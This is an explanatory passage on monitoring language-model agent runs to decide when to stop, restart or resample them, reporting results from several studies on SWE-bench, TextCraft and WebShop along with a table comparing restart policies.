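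In a sound run, the average factor is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If the chance of a match never exceeds 0.2, whatever happened earlier in the run, E has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. Chen and colleagues prove a more general limit for conditions learned from past runs, assuming that future runs resemble past ones and that the learned conditions don't depend too much on any single run.

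The rule was tested on coding tasks with Ministral 3 8B, a small model that solved 18.33% of them. The monitor stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded, saved 34.46% of the tokens, and raised the success rate among the remaining runs to 21.59%. For every 120 runs, it stopped 32, including 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Stopping alone therefore reduced the number of solved tasks, and whether it was worthwhile depends on how the overseer uses the saved tokens.

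### When a restart is worth it

Stopping a flagged run early saves tokens that can be used for a fresh attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested this on SWE-bench Verified with a small monitor that reads the agent's recent steps. With false triggers limited to 5%, stopping flagged runs saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four agents. Rescuing many runs this way required a looser limit.

With the limit at 25%, restarting the flagged runs from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because the restarts spoiled almost as many runs as they rescued. When the agent could inspect and reuse the code edits from the stopped run, success rose to 71.8% with the same monitor and the same alarms. With the limit at 10%, this kind of restart raised success by 3 to 4 points for three agents and used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens overall.

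The timing of a restart involves another trade-off. If the agent restarts too late, too few steps remain for the new attempt. Shen and colleagues compare the prefix value with R(b), the probability that a fresh run succeeds within b steps. If the total limit is B steps, they define the restart point as the first step t at which

R(B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ 0.10.

The billing agent's prefix value falls to 0.15 at step 6. With a limit of 100 steps, a fresh run would still have 94 steps, and its chance of success might be close to 0.50, so a restart is worthwhile. At step 95, the prefix value is even lower, but the five remaining steps would not be enough for a new attempt.

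Shen and colleagues used the prefix-value curves of their main agent's 47 failed runs to estimate the results of different restart policies. The table gives the expected success of a random attempt at the same tasks.

| When the agent restarts | Average step | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 7 | 0.57 |
| At the largest drop in prefix value | 29 | 0.56 |
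| At the certified point of no return | 43 | 0.53 |
| At the first mistake marked by a model (four models) | 19 to 44 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Always at step 30 | 30 | 0.27 |

Restarting runs at the steps that the four models marked as mistakes lowered expected success. When the marked step came late in a run, little time was left for a new attempt. The GPT-6 models also raised false alarms in successful runs, and restarting at any of those steps would have put a success at risk.

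The comparison favors the measured points. Shen and colleagues set a to zero by assuming that a policy based on prefix values never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Curves from failed runs alone can't test this assumption.

The assumption especially favors the restart point, which was at step 0 for 13 of the 30 runs that had one. Before the first step, continuing and restarting are the same, so any measured difference between them is due to chance. An overseer also couldn't know at that stage which attempts will fail. The expected success of 0.57 is therefore an upper limit.

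Shen and colleagues also ran 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing and a predicted 45% for restarting. In the 13 runs with a restart point at step 0, restarting did no better than continuing (26% and 27%), as expected. In the other 17, restarting succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the restart points were chosen where the estimated value of continuing was low.

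These results suggest that a well-timed restart can nearly double a failing run's chances of success. But finding the right step took hundreds of continuations per run, so a live overseer would need an estimate that takes less compute. The gain also depends on how well the agent does on a fresh attempt. For the weaker second agent, restarting at the measured point raised expected success by only 0.05.

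### Dropping and copying whole runs

An overseer who can run several attempts at once can compare them before any has finished. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) starts 15 runs of the same task in parallel and pauses them at a chosen step. A separate model, trained on the agent's earlier runs, estimates how much reward each will earn. The software then fills the 15 places again by drawing at random from the paused runs, with higher odds for those with higher estimates, so weak runs tend to disappear and strong ones continue in several copies.

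Hwang and colleagues also use the term "resampling", but their software draws whole histories instead of a new step. At the end, they keep the run with the highest reward.

This raised Llama-3.2-11B's score on TextCraft, a crafting game, from 0.296 for the best of 15 independent runs to 0.543, but it lowered the much stronger GPT-5.1's score from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's runs on this task were too uniform to train the value model well, so the software dropped some promising ones. Dropping a run that would have succeeded is a false trigger, and the net-gain formula implies that false triggers matter more when most runs are sound.

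In tests of resampling schedules with five parallel runs, more frequent resampling was not always better. On TextCraft, resampling four times gave worse results than resampling once or twice, and the best schedule was a single resampling at step 4 of at most 20. The best schedule was step 6 of 10 on WebShop, and steps 4 and 12 of 20 in a set of simulated science experiments.

A likely reason is that each resampling makes the runs more alike. Even if all five runs look equally good, each resampling has a (4/5)⁵, or 33%, chance of leaving out any given run. After four resamplings, the chance that two of the current runs come from different original runs is (4/5)⁴, or 41%. Chance in the early resamplings can therefore determine which history all the runs end up sharing, and if that history contains a wrong idea, every run has it.

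Resampling on a fixed schedule worked better than resampling only when a few runs held most of the weight. In WebShop, the best version of this adaptive rule scored 0.435, compared with 0.454 for the fixed schedule and 0.385 for the best of five independent runs. But the fixed schedule had an advantage, because Hwang and colleagues chose it after trying many combinations of steps, while they tried only three settings of the adaptive rule. To use a fixed schedule on a new kind of task, an overseer would first have to find out which steps to resample at.
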